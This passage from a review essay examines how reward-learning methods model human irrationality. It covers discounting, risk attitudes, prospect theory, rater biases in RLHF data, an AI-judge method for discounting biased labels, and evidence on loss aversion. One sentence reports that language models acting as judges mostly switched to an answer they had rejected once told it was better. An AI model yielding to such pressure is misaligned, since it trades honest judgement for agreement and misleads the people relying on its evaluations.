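The error is easiest to see if the analyst knows every reward except the benefit of exercise, and ignores random error. An analyst who assumes exponential discounting of 10% per step infers from the person going home that the benefit is at most 16/0.9, or about 17.8. An analyst who correctly assumes a naive planner with k = 1 infers a benefit between 27 and 32, because below 27 the person wouldn't have bought the membership and above 32 they would have exercised. The true value is 30. The inferred range depends on k. It is about 23.3 to 24 with k =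 0.5, and about 31.7 to 48 with k = 2. If the analyst takes k from a published study, any error in that k will carry over to the inferred benefit.

The type of planner matters as much as k. A sophisticated planner who never buys a membership looks just like someone with no interest in exercise, and a resolute planner looks like a patient person. Skalse and Abate leave open which type best describes people. They also prove that, however much of these planners' behavior an analyst observes, the reward can remain too ambiguous to find the best plan under another form of discounting.

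### Can the data separate impatience from present bias?

Fitting the bias to each person avoids borrowing a value of k, but a person's choices may contain too little information to estimate the bias well. Economists have studied this problem in dynamic discrete choice models, which, like IRL, infer preferences from sequences of decisions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) brings the two literatures together.

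In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) study sophisticated planners who have both an ordinary discount factor and a present-bias parameter. Without further assumptions, any pair of values for these parameters can fit the choices perfectly, given a suitable reward function. Economists therefore look for something that changes a person's future prospects but not the immediate payoff, and see how the person responds. This usually narrows the possible pairs to a few, but Abbring and colleagues find that only the product of the two parameters is easy to estimate precisely.

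A person with a present-bias parameter of 0.7 and a discount factor of 0.95 gives the next period a weight of 0.665 relative to now. Swapping the two values produces the same weight. But an analyst who regards present bias as a mistake and removes it will give the next period a weight of 0.95 in the first case and 0.7 in the second, and so could reach quite different conclusions about what pension the person wants.

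Abbring and colleagues recommend looking for preference reversals and for people who give something up to restrict their own future options. Beth's detour is evidence of this kind, since she walks further to keep herself away from the donuts. Most RLHF data contains no such evidence, because raters compare finished outputs and don't have to follow a plan themselves.

Another option is to treat the reward as known. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) does this and fits the parameters of the discount function to the times when a person switches actions. This suits laboratory tasks in which the experimenter sets the payoffs, but a method meant to discover what people want can't take the reward as given. For comparisons of clips of behavior, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) advises skepticism about building in a discount factor below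 1, because people don't usually discount exponentially. It suggests approximating hyperbolic discounting instead, but describes its guidance as speculative.

### Drivers who expect the worst

Attitudes to risk create a similar problem. Someone who stays far behind the car in front may dislike being close to other cars, or may think the other driver is likely to brake. Standard IRL assumes that people weigh outcomes by their actual probabilities, so it has to attribute the distance to the driver's preferences.

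Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, model a person as considering a whole set of probability distributions, the risk envelope, and judging each action by the worst of them:

perceived cost = the maximum, over all q in the envelope, of Σ qᵢ · costᵢ

A person is risk-neutral if the envelope contains only the true probabilities, and considers only the worst case if it contains every possible distribution. Suppose following closely carries a penalty of 10 if the car in front brakes and none otherwise, and the car brakes 30% of the time. A risk-neutral driver expects a penalty of 3, while a driver whose envelope allows a braking probability of up to 85% expects a penalty of 8.5.

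Ten people drove in a simulator behind an erratic car that began a new maneuver every 1.5 seconds. Singh and colleagues used one minute of each person's driving to fit that person's envelope and the weights the person put on factors such as distance and smoothness, then predicted another minute of the same person's driving. Their errors in predicting the distance between the cars were 2.6% to 22.0% lower, or about 11% on average, than those of a risk-neutral method that also allowed for Boltzmann-style error. Most of the large gains came from the most cautious drivers.

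The two methods could also give different estimates of what a driver wanted. For one driver, the risk-neutral method gave a weight of 0.23 to not falling behind and 0.19 to not getting too close. With the risk envelope, the weights were 0.64 and 0.07. For another driver, the weights hardly changed, although the predictions improved by 22%. Because nobody knows the drivers' true weights, the better predictions are only indirect evidence that the risk-envelope weights are closer to them.

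This method doesn't depend on Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, and its fitted envelopes look little like them. One cautious driver behaved as if the chance of the other car braking were between about 0.5 and 0.85, when it was 0.3. Tversky and Kahneman's weighting formula for losses turns 0.3 into about 0.33. A second driver acted as if braking were very unlikely and was unsure how often the car would speed up, so no single correction would have fitted both drivers. But Singh and colleagues hadn't told the drivers the probabilities, so some of the apparent risk aversion may be a wrong guess about the other car, which could disappear with practice.

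Singh and colleagues criticize earlier methods that choose the risk measure in advance. One of their examples is *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ratliff and Mazumdar, 2017), which uses models of decision-making from behavioral economics. Ratliff and Mazumdar demonstrated their method on a standard grid world and a simulation of ride-sharing passengers responding to prices. A method with a fixed risk measure depends much more on whether that measure describes people correctly.

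### Robots that expect prospect theory

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, gave robots the full machinery of cumulative prospect theory, the 1992 version. The robot values each action with the theory's value function and weighting formulas, then predicts the person's choice with

P(action) ∝ exp(β × prospect-theory value of the action)

The Boltzmann-rational model uses the expected reward instead of the prospect-theory value. In both cases the robot already knows the rewards and probabilities, so the experiments test predictions of behavior, not inference of values. Kwon and colleagues fitted the bias parameters to people's choices.

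In the first experiment, 30 online workers imagined approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. They could stop and pay a fine for being late, or accelerate and risk a $500 ticket. Most chose to stop even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, although accelerating had the higher expected reward at those odds. Prospect theory predicted these choices much better than the Boltzmann-rational model. When the light had a 95% chance of turning red, stopping was the best choice and the two models predicted people's choices equally well.

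In the second experiment, 50 people chose which of two cup towers to build with a robot. The stable tower earned 20 points for certain. The unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average if a collapse earned nothing. Most people chose the stable tower. Prospect theory predicted the choices better than the Boltzmann-rational model did, with a log Kullback-Leibler divergence between predicted and actual choices of −8.7 versus −1.3 (lower is better).

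This gap was almost guaranteed. Since a positive β can't reverse a preference, the Boltzmann-rational model can do no better here than predict an even split, and an even split scores −1.3 when about 85% of people choose one option. Prospect theory adds five parameters, enough to reproduce almost any division between two towers, and Kwon and colleagues scored both models on the same choices they had used to fit them. Their significance tests don't help much either, because they have 29 degrees of freedom, which matches the 30 sets of parameters drawn while fitting each model rather than the 50 people. The tests therefore show that the fitting procedure gives stable results, but they don't show that new participants would choose the same way.

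Prospect theory's published parameters also predict the wrong tower choice. With α = 0.88 and γ = 0.61, the stable tower has a value of about 14.0 and the unstable one about 15.7, so Tversky and Kahneman's median participant would be expected to choose the unstable tower. This happens because the weighting formula turns a 20% chance of success into 26%. Without probability weighting, the unstable tower's value drops to 12.0 and the prediction is correct. Loss aversion plays no part because neither tower can produce a loss under these equations. A robot using the 1992 paper's constants would have reached for the wrong cup, but the actual robot avoided this because its parameters were fitted.

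A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix is more convincing. Seventeen people played two maze games, and Kwon and colleagues fitted the models to each person's moves in one game and tested them on the other. Prospect theory still predicted better. Twelve of the 17 gave up a certain reward of 2 for a 5% chance of 25, and 15 accepted a lower average reward to avoid a 5% chance of losing 10. Tversky and Kahneman's parameter values predict both choices. Probability weighting thus improves predictions for the rare outcomes in the mazes, although it worsens them for the 20% chance in the tower task.

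Kwon and colleagues also had ten people build towers with a real robot arm. People built the stable tower in 75% of trials, and the robot that used prospect theory to predict their choices got in their way less often. With that robot, they finished sooner (t = 2.89) and the arm traveled a shorter distance (t = 2.24, just below the usual two-sided significance threshold of 2.26 for a sample this size). Good predictions clearly help a robot collaborate, but any model that predicted the stable tower would have helped as much.

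### Newer work on robots and risk

Later studies come closer to what a reward model has to do, but the evidence from people is still limited. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, had ten people push a robot's handle toward a target. On each attempt the robot either helped or shoved the handle sideways, and a screen showed the probability of a shove, from 10% to 90%. Participants could relax or brace against it. Five braced almost regardless of the probability, and the other five braced more often as it rose.

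Lin and colleagues fitted both prospect theory and a plain logistic regression with no psychological assumptions to each person's choices. The two fitted about equally well. The prospect-theory parameters changed a lot with the starting values of the fitting procedure. The task made loss aversion impossible to estimate, because the benefit of success and the pain of failure affected choices only through their sum.

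When the chance of a shove was 10%, the five flexible participants typically braced less than 10% of the time, and when it was 90%, more than half of them braced more than 90% of the time. Lin and colleagues interpret this as underestimating low probabilities and overestimating high ones, roughly the reverse of the usual prospect-theory pattern. But we can't infer how likely people think a shove is from how often they brace, because someone who judged the probabilities perfectly would do the same. In Lin and colleagues' model, bracing raises the expected payoff by twice the probability of a shove, minus a penalty for effort. If the penalty is 1.3, which is within the range they fitted for these participants, the best policy is never to brace when the chance of a shove is below 65% and always to brace when it is above.

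*Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind* (Smith and Zhang, 2025) also uses prospect theory, but its agent infers a partner's risk attitude while the two cooperate. The agent coordinated better than one that assumed a rational partner, but the partners were simulated.

*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of reward inference. Users compared possible actions for a robot moving through a crowd, where each action could lead to many outcomes, including collisions. One learner assumed that users weigh outcomes by their probabilities. The other put the prospect-theory equations inside the Bradley-Terry rule and estimated the bias parameters together with the reward. When simulated users followed prospect theory, the second learner eventually chose better actions, and the first stayed worse even with more data. When the users had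 no bias, the first learner did better, and the extra parameters made the second learn less efficiently.

Tung and colleagues gave one set of simulated users Tversky and Kahneman's median values, including λ = 2.25, and another set a stronger bias, with λ = 3. The study therefore shows how much the correction helps if people are at least as biased as the 1992 estimates imply. It didn't simulate users with a λ of, say, 1.3. Tung and colleagues also used γ = 0.61, which Tversky and Kahneman estimated for a different weighting function. With this γ, the study's function turns a 1% chance into about 8%, while the original gives 5.5%, a sizable difference when the rare event is a collision. They leave tests on people for future work.

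### Where published numbers enter

The methods differ in what their designers fixed beforehand, as the table shows.

| Method | Fixed in advance | Fitted to choices | Whose choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Hyperbolic curve | k, planner type, beliefs, utilities, error | Cartoon characters' |
| Abbring and colleagues | Present-bias equation, sophisticated planning | Present-bias parameter, discount factor, utilities | Simulated people's |
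| Singh and colleagues | Worst-case rule | Risk envelope, cost weights | 10 drivers' |
| Kwon and colleagues | Prospect-theory equations, rewards | λ, curvature, probability weighting | 30, 50 and 17 people's |
| Lin and colleagues | Prospect-theory equations, equal gain and loss | Probability weighting, effort cost | 10 people's |
| Tung and colleagues | Prospect-theory equations | Bias parameters, reward weights | Simulated users' |

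None of the methods fitted to real people uses a published λ, γ or k. If new research showed that average loss aversion is half as strong as Tversky and Kahneman reported, Kwon and colleagues' robot would fit a smaller λ. The published numbers matter in simulations such as the crowd-navigation study, where they determine how biased the simulated people are and therefore how useful the correction appears.

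Fitting the parameters protects less against a wrong equation. Kwon and colleagues allow λ to fall below 1, so their model can describe someone who cares more about gains than losses. But they keep γ between 0 and 1, which builds in the usual overweighting of small probabilities. If someone ignores rare dangers, other parameters have to account for that behavior. When the reward is also unknown, some of the error can end up in the reward estimate.

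Fitting also needs data that a practical system may not have. Kwon and colleagues warn that their model could overfit when data is scarce, and Lin and colleagues got unstable estimates even with about 100 attempts or more per person. A chatbot developer with a few ratings from each user would be tempted to use one value for everybody, most likely a published estimate.

Recent work fits a wider range of departures from rationality. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) extends the approach to what people pay attention to. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences together with discounting, lapses, a tendency to repeat choices, and the probability of looking only one step ahead. Its decision-makers are language models, so there was little reason to use constants from experiments on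 students.

A fitted bias can still become inaccurate as a person learns. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods, including Evans and colleagues', assume that a person's way of choosing stays the same, and it studies people who are still learning to act well. Some participants in Lin and colleagues' study behaved differently in their first block of trials, then settled on always bracing. Fitting parameters to that first block would have misrepresented a beginner's uncertainty as a lasting attitude to risk.

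## Biases in human feedback on AI outputs, and a method that discounts them

The robot experiments confronted people with risks, such as a tower that might collapse, whereas the raters who supply the data for most reward models only read two pieces of text and pick one. Researchers have found that these raters often fail to object when someone swaps their choice, score the same answer very differently on different occasions, and respond to small changes in wording. But hardly any of this research tests whether raters have the biases that bias-aware methods assume, and the most direct attempt to discount cognitive biases in RLHF data has so far used only simulated labels.

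### Swapped choices

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that someone has replaced your choice with the option you turned down. In the original experiment, from 2005, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the same swap on people rating chatbot answers.

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and gave each of them 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of preferences about chatbot conversations. On ten of the 20 trials, after the person picked the better answer, a new page showed only that answer and asked for a reason. But on four of those ten, the page showed the other answer instead and presented it as the one they had selected.

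Raters objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, leaving 91% unchallenged (95% confidence interval 86% to 94%), and 39 of the 50 raters never objected. One rater had chosen an answer explaining that Venus is the morning star but, when shown an answer that called Lucifer a planet, praised it as specific and accurate.

Cases like that were a minority. Wu used language models to sort the written reasons by the answer they described, and only 21% clearly described the swapped-in answer. Another 34.5% described the answer the rater had originally chosen, so the original preference seems to have survived in about a third of the trials. A further 35.5% were too vague to classify. Nine raters who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Some people may have noticed but said nothing because objecting to a website is awkward and they were being paid to finish.

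Choice blindness has recurred in several settings. Wu cites experiments on moral attitudes, where people noticed 33% to 50% of the swaps, and others on political and religious views. Most of these studies extend the effect to new material instead of repeating the original procedure, and most have co-authors from the original team. Two 2025 studies by other groups complicate the interpretation. One found signs in pupil measurements that some people register a swap without reporting it, and the other found that the effect depends on how competent the experimenter seems. The evidence that choice blindness exists therefore looks fairly strong, but the size of the effect varies a lot with the material and with what counts as noticing.

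The experiment suggests that many raters hold their preferences loosely, which is a reason to expect noisy labels, but it doesn't show a bias in any particular direction. The 91% is not an error rate for preference labels, because in ordinary annotation nobody swaps the rater's choice before it is recorded. The same raters' agreement with the dataset's existing labels may matter more. They agreed on 56.1% of pairs, and guessing would have given 50%.

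Wu also trained reward models on HH-RLHF after swapping some of the labels at random. The average reward gap between chosen and rejected answers halved at a swap rate of about 16% for a small model and 33% for a larger one, while accuracy on new pairs barely fell. A correct fit to noisier labels should have smaller gaps, though Wu presents the result as hidden damage. If 90% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the gap is ln 9, or 2.2, with β = 1. Swapping 16% of the labels at random lowers A's share to 77% and the gap to 1.2, which still ranks A above B.

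Labeling errors do more harm when they cluster on close calls than when they are random. The small model reversed about 20% of its preferences when Wu swapped 30% of the labels at random, and 40% when Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps.

### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some ratings don't express any preference. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers, they found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One rater scored the same routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at both 87 and 54.

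Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases, including the greeting, as non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no preference to report. They classified another 14, including the Kanye West answer, as preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever catches their attention. These classifications are interpretive, and they can't show how common inconsistency is because all 44 cases were already inconsistent. The share of similar pairs in PRISM with conflicting scores is 20% in the main analysis but 55% in a robustness check that uses the same similarity threshold.

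Ghafouri and colleagues' second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (2026), in which Americans rated how harmful prompts were. The researchers picked out three pairs of prompts that ask for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for ways to override a reactor's safety controls 100 and a reworded version 0.

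They then tested whether leaving out inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict. They repeatedly drew panels of five raters, counted a score above 50 as a verdict of "harmful", and compared panels of consistent raters with panels drawn from everyone. They report that filtering changed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. Their appendix, however, reports that 17 prompts changed when they used only the more consistent raters and 11 changed when they used only the less consistent ones. These add up to 28, which would be 18.6% of about 150 prompts. If the 18.6% comes from this sum, then removing inconsistent raters changed only about 11% of the labels.

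The measure of inconsistency is also questionable because it can count reasonable distinctions between prompts as inconsistency. For each theme, such as self-harm, Ghafouri and colleagues divided the variance of a person's ratings by the variance they would expect from a random selection of that person's ratings. But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Someone who rates a question about the warning signs of self-harm 5 and a request for methods 95 counts as less consistent than someone who rates both 95. This might partly explain why the more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, a gap that Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as evidence that inconsistency is biased toward leniency.

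They didn't train reward models on the filtered ratings, and they leave open whether filtering would help. Filtering could also discard real differences of opinion. *PluriHarms* reports that predictions tailored to individual raters are more accurate than predictions of the consensus, so at least some disagreement between raters is stable enough to predict.

A preference-learning method can treat a person who scores a greeting at 10 one day and 100 the next as a noisy rater, and a low β describes them reasonably well. Sensitivity to wording is harder to correct for, because a method would need to know which wordings raise scores and by how much, and neither dataset provides a general rule.

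### When the question or the instructions shape the answer

Developers could also try to make people's feedback fit the model instead of changing the model to fit people. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simple game in which a vehicle loses one point per move, gains one per coin, and gains 50 for reaching a goal.

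Participants compared short clips of the vehicle's path. Researchers usually assume, as Christiano and colleagues did, that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. People may instead prefer the clip with less regret, meaning that its moves are closer to the best possible play. Suppose one clip shows three moves away from the goal that collect two coins, for a total of −1, and another shows three moves straight toward the goal, for a total of −3. The first has the higher total, but the second has less regret because it leaves the vehicle six moves closer to the goal than the first does.

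Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues first showed each clip's total reward or regret beside it, with about 40 people in each group. This moved choices toward the rule that matched the number shown. Training people to apply one of the rules also moved their choices toward it, with ten people per group, but in a new game only the training on total reward had a significant effect. Changing the question was the weakest intervention. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices slightly toward the total-reward rule (p < 0.05, nine people per group), but asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with an element of chance, a question meant to favor a third rule moved choices significantly toward the regret rule instead.

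In the new game, untrained people's choices fit the regret rule better than trained people's choices fit the total-reward rule. A method can therefore assume the wrong choice rule even when nobody is biased. The study doesn't test irrationality or risk aversion, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the two rules largely coincide when people judge single chatbot answers.

Instructions to raters can also produce systematic patterns in their feedback. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) treated RLHF as a kind of survey and examined OpenAI's public technical reports and product documents from 2017 onward. They found that developers tell raters in advance how to interpret good behavior, then filter out or merge disagreements. If developers instruct raters to favor caution, a rater who marks down a frank answer is following instructions, and a method that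 corrected this as a bias would undo what the developers asked for.

The best-documented directional bias in RLHF data is people's tendency to prefer responses that match the user's views, which isn't one of the classic effects from behavioral economics. More data won't remove a bias like this. Sharma and colleagues found the tendency by analyzing existing preference data, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* recounts (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026).

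Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that stress might have a similar effect. Suppose 60% of rested raters prefer the more measured of two answers, but only 30% of distressed raters do. If half the labels come from distressed raters, 45% of all labels favor the measured answer, and the reward model learns the wrong ranking. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer five predictions and a plan for a pilot study but have not measured the effect. Most public evidence about strain among such workers concerns content moderation, not the ranking of chatbot answers.

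### Using an AI judge to discount labels

Horter and colleagues cite D'Alonzo and colleagues for their premise that cognitive biases affect human feedback. They cite the same work and an earlier version of the Hatgis-Kessell study on framing and anchoring, but neither measured anchoring in raters. The premise is plausible, but it has less direct support than the citations suggest.

Their method gives each label its own rationality parameter, whereas some earlier work fitted one to each type of feedback. A language model acts as a judge and estimates D_f, the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the rater's choice. The label then gets

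β = logistic(k(θ − D_f))

where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. In the main experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.40. A label with a D_f of 0.3 gets a β of 0.95, and one with a D_f of 0.5 gets 0.05, so the method comes close to keeping labels on one side of the threshold and ignoring the rest.

The judge assesses both the situation and the answer that the rater chose. In the Linda problem, people read about a politically active woman and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, although it can't be more probable than the first. A rater who chooses the first keeps a high β, even though the question tends to mislead people.

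Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The smaller, BRU, has 205 questions on eight biases:

- anchoring
- the base rate fallacy (ignoring how common something is)
- the conjunction fallacy (the Linda problem)
- the gambler's fallacy (expecting a run of luck to reverse)
- insensitivity to sample size
- overconfidence
- the regression fallacy (inventing causes for a return to the average)
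- the sunk cost fallacy (continuing because of what one has already spent)

The larger, CogBias, has 30,000 test cases on 30 biases. Horter and colleagues left out stereotyping, which they regard as a social bias, and used the other 29.

Horter and colleagues paired a sound answer with a biased one for each question. They created the preference labels themselves, without human raters, and marked the biased answer as better three times as often as the sound one. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train the language model Mistral-7B. On CogBias, the resulting model chose the sound answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before any of this training and about 1.8% for models trained with a fixed β.

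### Three biased labels to one sound one

The collapse to 1.8% follows from the way Horter and colleagues constructed the labels. Let Δ be the reward of the sound answer minus the reward of the biased one. With a fixed β, the best fit to labels that favor the biased answer three to one is

Δ = −ln(3)/β

This is −1.1 if β = 1 and −11 if β = 0.1, so a language model trained to maximize the reward learns to pick the biased answer nearly every time. Giving each question a random β doesn't help either, because it doesn't favor the sound labels.

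Now let the sound label have a rationality parameter β_s and each biased label β_b. The loss for the question is

−log logistic(β_s Δ) − 3 log logistic(−β_b Δ)

At Δ = 0, the sound label pushes Δ up with a force of β_s/2, and the three biased labels together push it down with a force of 3β_b/2. The loss has a single minimum, so Δ ends up positive only if β_b is less than a third of β_s. With β_s = 0.95 and β_b = 0.05, the best fit is Δ ≈ 2.5, and the reward model clearly favors the sound answer.

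Small differences in the judge's estimates are enough to cause this. If the sound label has a D_f of 0.35 and the biased ones 0.45, the sound label gets a β of 0.82 and the biased ones 0.18. When Horter and colleagues scored only how likely the situation was to provoke a bias, sound and biased labels got the same β, so accuracy on BRU was 9.4%, close to the 9.9% with a fixed β. Scoring only the chosen response raised accuracy to 54.6%.

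Horter and colleagues also varied the proportion of biased labels on CogBias:

| Biased labels per sound label | β_b must be below | Correct with β = 1 | Correct with adjusted β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | β_s | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | β_s/3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | β_s/5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The method's benefit thus depends on how often real raters give biased answers, which the experiment doesn't measure. If fewer than half of the labels on each question were biased, a fixed β would already rank the answers correctly.

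Discounting biased labels seems to account for about 20 points of the improvement over the untrained model, rather than 25. The untrained model scored 42.4% on a test with two options, where guessing would score 50%, which suggests that some of its responses weren't a clear A or B. Training penalized such responses, so part of the improvement may come from learning the format. The training data had one biased label for every sound one, so a model trained with a fixed β should learn the format but nothing about bias. That model scored 47.9%.

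### How accurate the judge has to be

The method beat the fixed β by more than 80 percentage points on the 21 types of bias for which the judge was more than 85% accurate, but its gain was at most 1 point on the four for which the judge was less than 55% accurate.

Simple arithmetic gives a similar threshold. Suppose the judge gives full weight to labels it classifies as sound and none to those it classifies as biased, and it is right on a fraction *a* of the questions about some bias. Out of 100 questions, the sound labels have a total weight of 100*a* and the biased ones 300(1 − *a*), so the sound labels outweigh the biased ones only if *a* is above 75%. In general, the judge has to be right more often than the raters are wrong. This simplification assumes that the reward model learns one overall tendency for each bias, but it fits the data fairly well, since every type with almost no improvement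 had a judge accuracy below 80%.

Horter and colleagues are more optimistic about poor judges. They added noise to the judge's scores until its accuracy fell from 83% to 57%, and found that correct adjustments to β were still larger on average than mistaken ones. But they only recalculated β and didn't retrain the models. They also compared only the sizes of correct and mistaken adjustments, not the number of each. If there are three biased labels for every sound one, a judge that is right 57% of the time would probably leave the ranking wrong.

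The method also relied on information that a developer might not have. Horter and colleagues calibrated the judge with 20 annotated examples of each bias, reversing its scores wherever it was systematically wrong. After this step, its accuracy on CogBias was 82.2%. The calibration requires knowing which bias a question might provoke, which ordinary preference data doesn't include. They also chose k and θ using questions with known answers.

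Since the judge can largely override the label, a natural comparison would be to train on the judge's verdicts and ignore the simulated raters, but Horter and colleagues compared their method only with fixed and random values of β. AI judges also have weaknesses. When Wu told thirteen language models that the answer they had rejected was much better and asked them to reconsider, the median model switched to that answer 91.4% of the time.

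The method doesn't use published estimates of any bias, so a smaller loss-aversion coefficient wouldn't change its equations. But the psychology can influence which answers the judge treats as biased. An answer that commits the conjunction fallacy violates the laws of probability. If people rarely made that mistake, the judge would rarely have anything to discount, and the method would do little harm. The sunk cost fallacy is harder to identify, because someone who continues with an expensive project may have good reasons. If the judge learned an exaggerated account of that bias from its training text, it could discount people's sincere preferences.

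Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk of paternalism. They defend the method by arguing that it reinterprets choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational. That defense is only as strong as the experiments, and it is weaker for most chatbot comparisons, which have no answer key to show whether the judge or the rater was right.

### Anchoring is rarely part of the choice model

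Horter and colleagues treat anchoring as something for the judge to spot, and their choice rule has no term for it. The other methods discussed so far also lack such a term, and preference-learning methods that include one seem to be rare. Horter and colleagues did test whether training a model on BRU improved its score on 100 anchoring questions from CogBias. The trained model scored 44.3%, compared with 37.7% for the untrained model. Both scores are below the 50% expected from guessing, so the improvement may again have more to do with the answer format than with anchoring.

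The evidence that anchoring affects people who rate AI outputs is also thin. *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020) describes itself as the first study of the question. It used 77 crowdworkers in a two-by-two design. If each person took part in only one condition, each condition had about 19 people, enough to reliably detect only fairly large effects.

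Anchoring would be easy to add to a model of numerical ratings. Suppose a rater thinks an answer deserves 50 but has just given another answer 90, and the earlier score has a weight of 0.2, close to the value found in the virtual-reality study of platform heights. The rater gives 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 50 = 58. With the correct weight, a method can recover the original opinion as (58 − 18)/0.8 = 50. But if the rater isn't anchored and gives 50, the same correction yields 40.

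Developers can avoid most of the anchoring problem by showing answers to each rater in random order. Every answer then follows high and low scores about equally often, so anchoring pulls all the averages toward the same middle value. If the anchor has a weight of 0.2, the gaps between answers shrink by a fifth, but the ranking stays the same. In pairwise comparisons, raters don't give a number, so it isn't obvious what the anchor would be. A correction would be more useful where an interface shows a suggested score before the rater gives one, because the anchor is recorded and can differ systematically from one answer to the next.

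## Replications of loss aversion and probability weighting

Few preference-learning methods model anchoring, but several rely on two parts of prospect theory, loss aversion and probability weighting. Researchers have retested both on thousands of people, and they keep finding probability weighting when people choose between gambles with stated odds. Most studies also find loss aversion, but its size varies so much with the participants, the stakes and the wording of the questions that no single value of λ, the loss-aversion coefficient, describes people in general.

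### Whether the effects exist

A large replication of prospect theory tested probability weighting much more thoroughly than loss aversion. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) put 17 questions from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper to 4,098 people in 19 countries, with the sums of money adjusted to local incomes. The original participants had clearly preferred one option on 16 of these questions, and the new participants preferred the same option on 15 of those 16. Most effects were smaller than in 1979.

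In one question, people chose between a 45% chance of 6,000 and a 90% chance of 3,000. In another, they chose between a 0.1% chance of 6,000 and a 0.2% chance of 3,000. The smaller prize is twice as likely in both, so someone who weighs prizes by their actual probabilities should choose the larger prize both times or the smaller one both times. But in all 19 countries, people were more willing to try for the larger prize when both chances were tiny.

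But every gamble in the study offered only gains or only losses, and such gambles can't reveal λ. In a choice between two losses, λ multiplies the value of both options and cancels out. Measuring λ requires a mixed gamble, one that could win or lose money, so this successful replication leaves loss aversion almost untested.

The results also describe groups better than individuals. Prospect theory could account for 91% of people's answers to pairs of questions like the one above, but nearly half of those answers fit expected utility theory equally well, and the other 9% fit neither theory. A method that applies the average distortion to every user will therefore misdescribe many of them.

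Evidence for loss aversion is weaker in samples that resemble the general public. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,000 American adults in three representative samples, with real money at stake. One question offered a coin flip that would win $10 or lose $12. The flip loses $1 on average, so accepting it suggests that a person gives losses less weight than gains, which Chapman and colleagues call loss tolerance. In one of the representative samples, 60% accepted, compared with 28% of students at the University of Pittsburgh. Economists who predicted the results expected 31% of the students and 30% of the public to accept.

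Only 39% of the public preferred a coin flip for $15 to a certain $5.90, although the flip was worth $7.50 on average, so people weren't simply fond of gambling. Their choices were a very poor fit for a model in which people take losses lightly because a study limits how much they can lose.

Chapman and colleagues used a longer series of questions tailored to each person and estimated that 47% to 57% of the public was loss tolerant, compared with 16% to 32% of students. They see this as support for prospect theory's broader claim that people treat gains and losses differently. But a bias-aware method also has to get the direction of the difference right. If half of its users have a λ below 1, correcting everyone's choices with a λ of 2 makes the estimates for that half worse than no correction would.

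### How large loss aversion is

In the most comprehensive meta-analysis, *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) collected 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25, which Tung and colleagues gave to their simulated robot users, is above that range. The range describes uncertainty about the mean, and individual estimates vary much more. In an earlier version, Brown and colleagues (2021) reported that 94% of the estimates were above 1 and that the median was 1.69. A minority of very high estimates pulls the mean above the median.

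Walasek, Mullett and Stewart reached a much lower average of 1.31 in 2018. The lower end of their confidence interval was 1.1, so their result still favors some loss aversion. According to *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses* (Zeif and Yechiam, 2022), they had 19 estimates from 17 articles, and only six showed significant loss aversion.

Part of the gap comes from which studies each team included. Walasek and colleagues used only published experiments with mixed gambles whose original data they could obtain. Brown and colleagues accepted any empirical estimate of λ, including ones based on stock prices, television game shows and surveys about transportation. They also describe a narrower meta-analysis of consumers' brand choices, which estimated λ at 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model. Its unpublished studies tended to show less loss aversion than its published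 ones.

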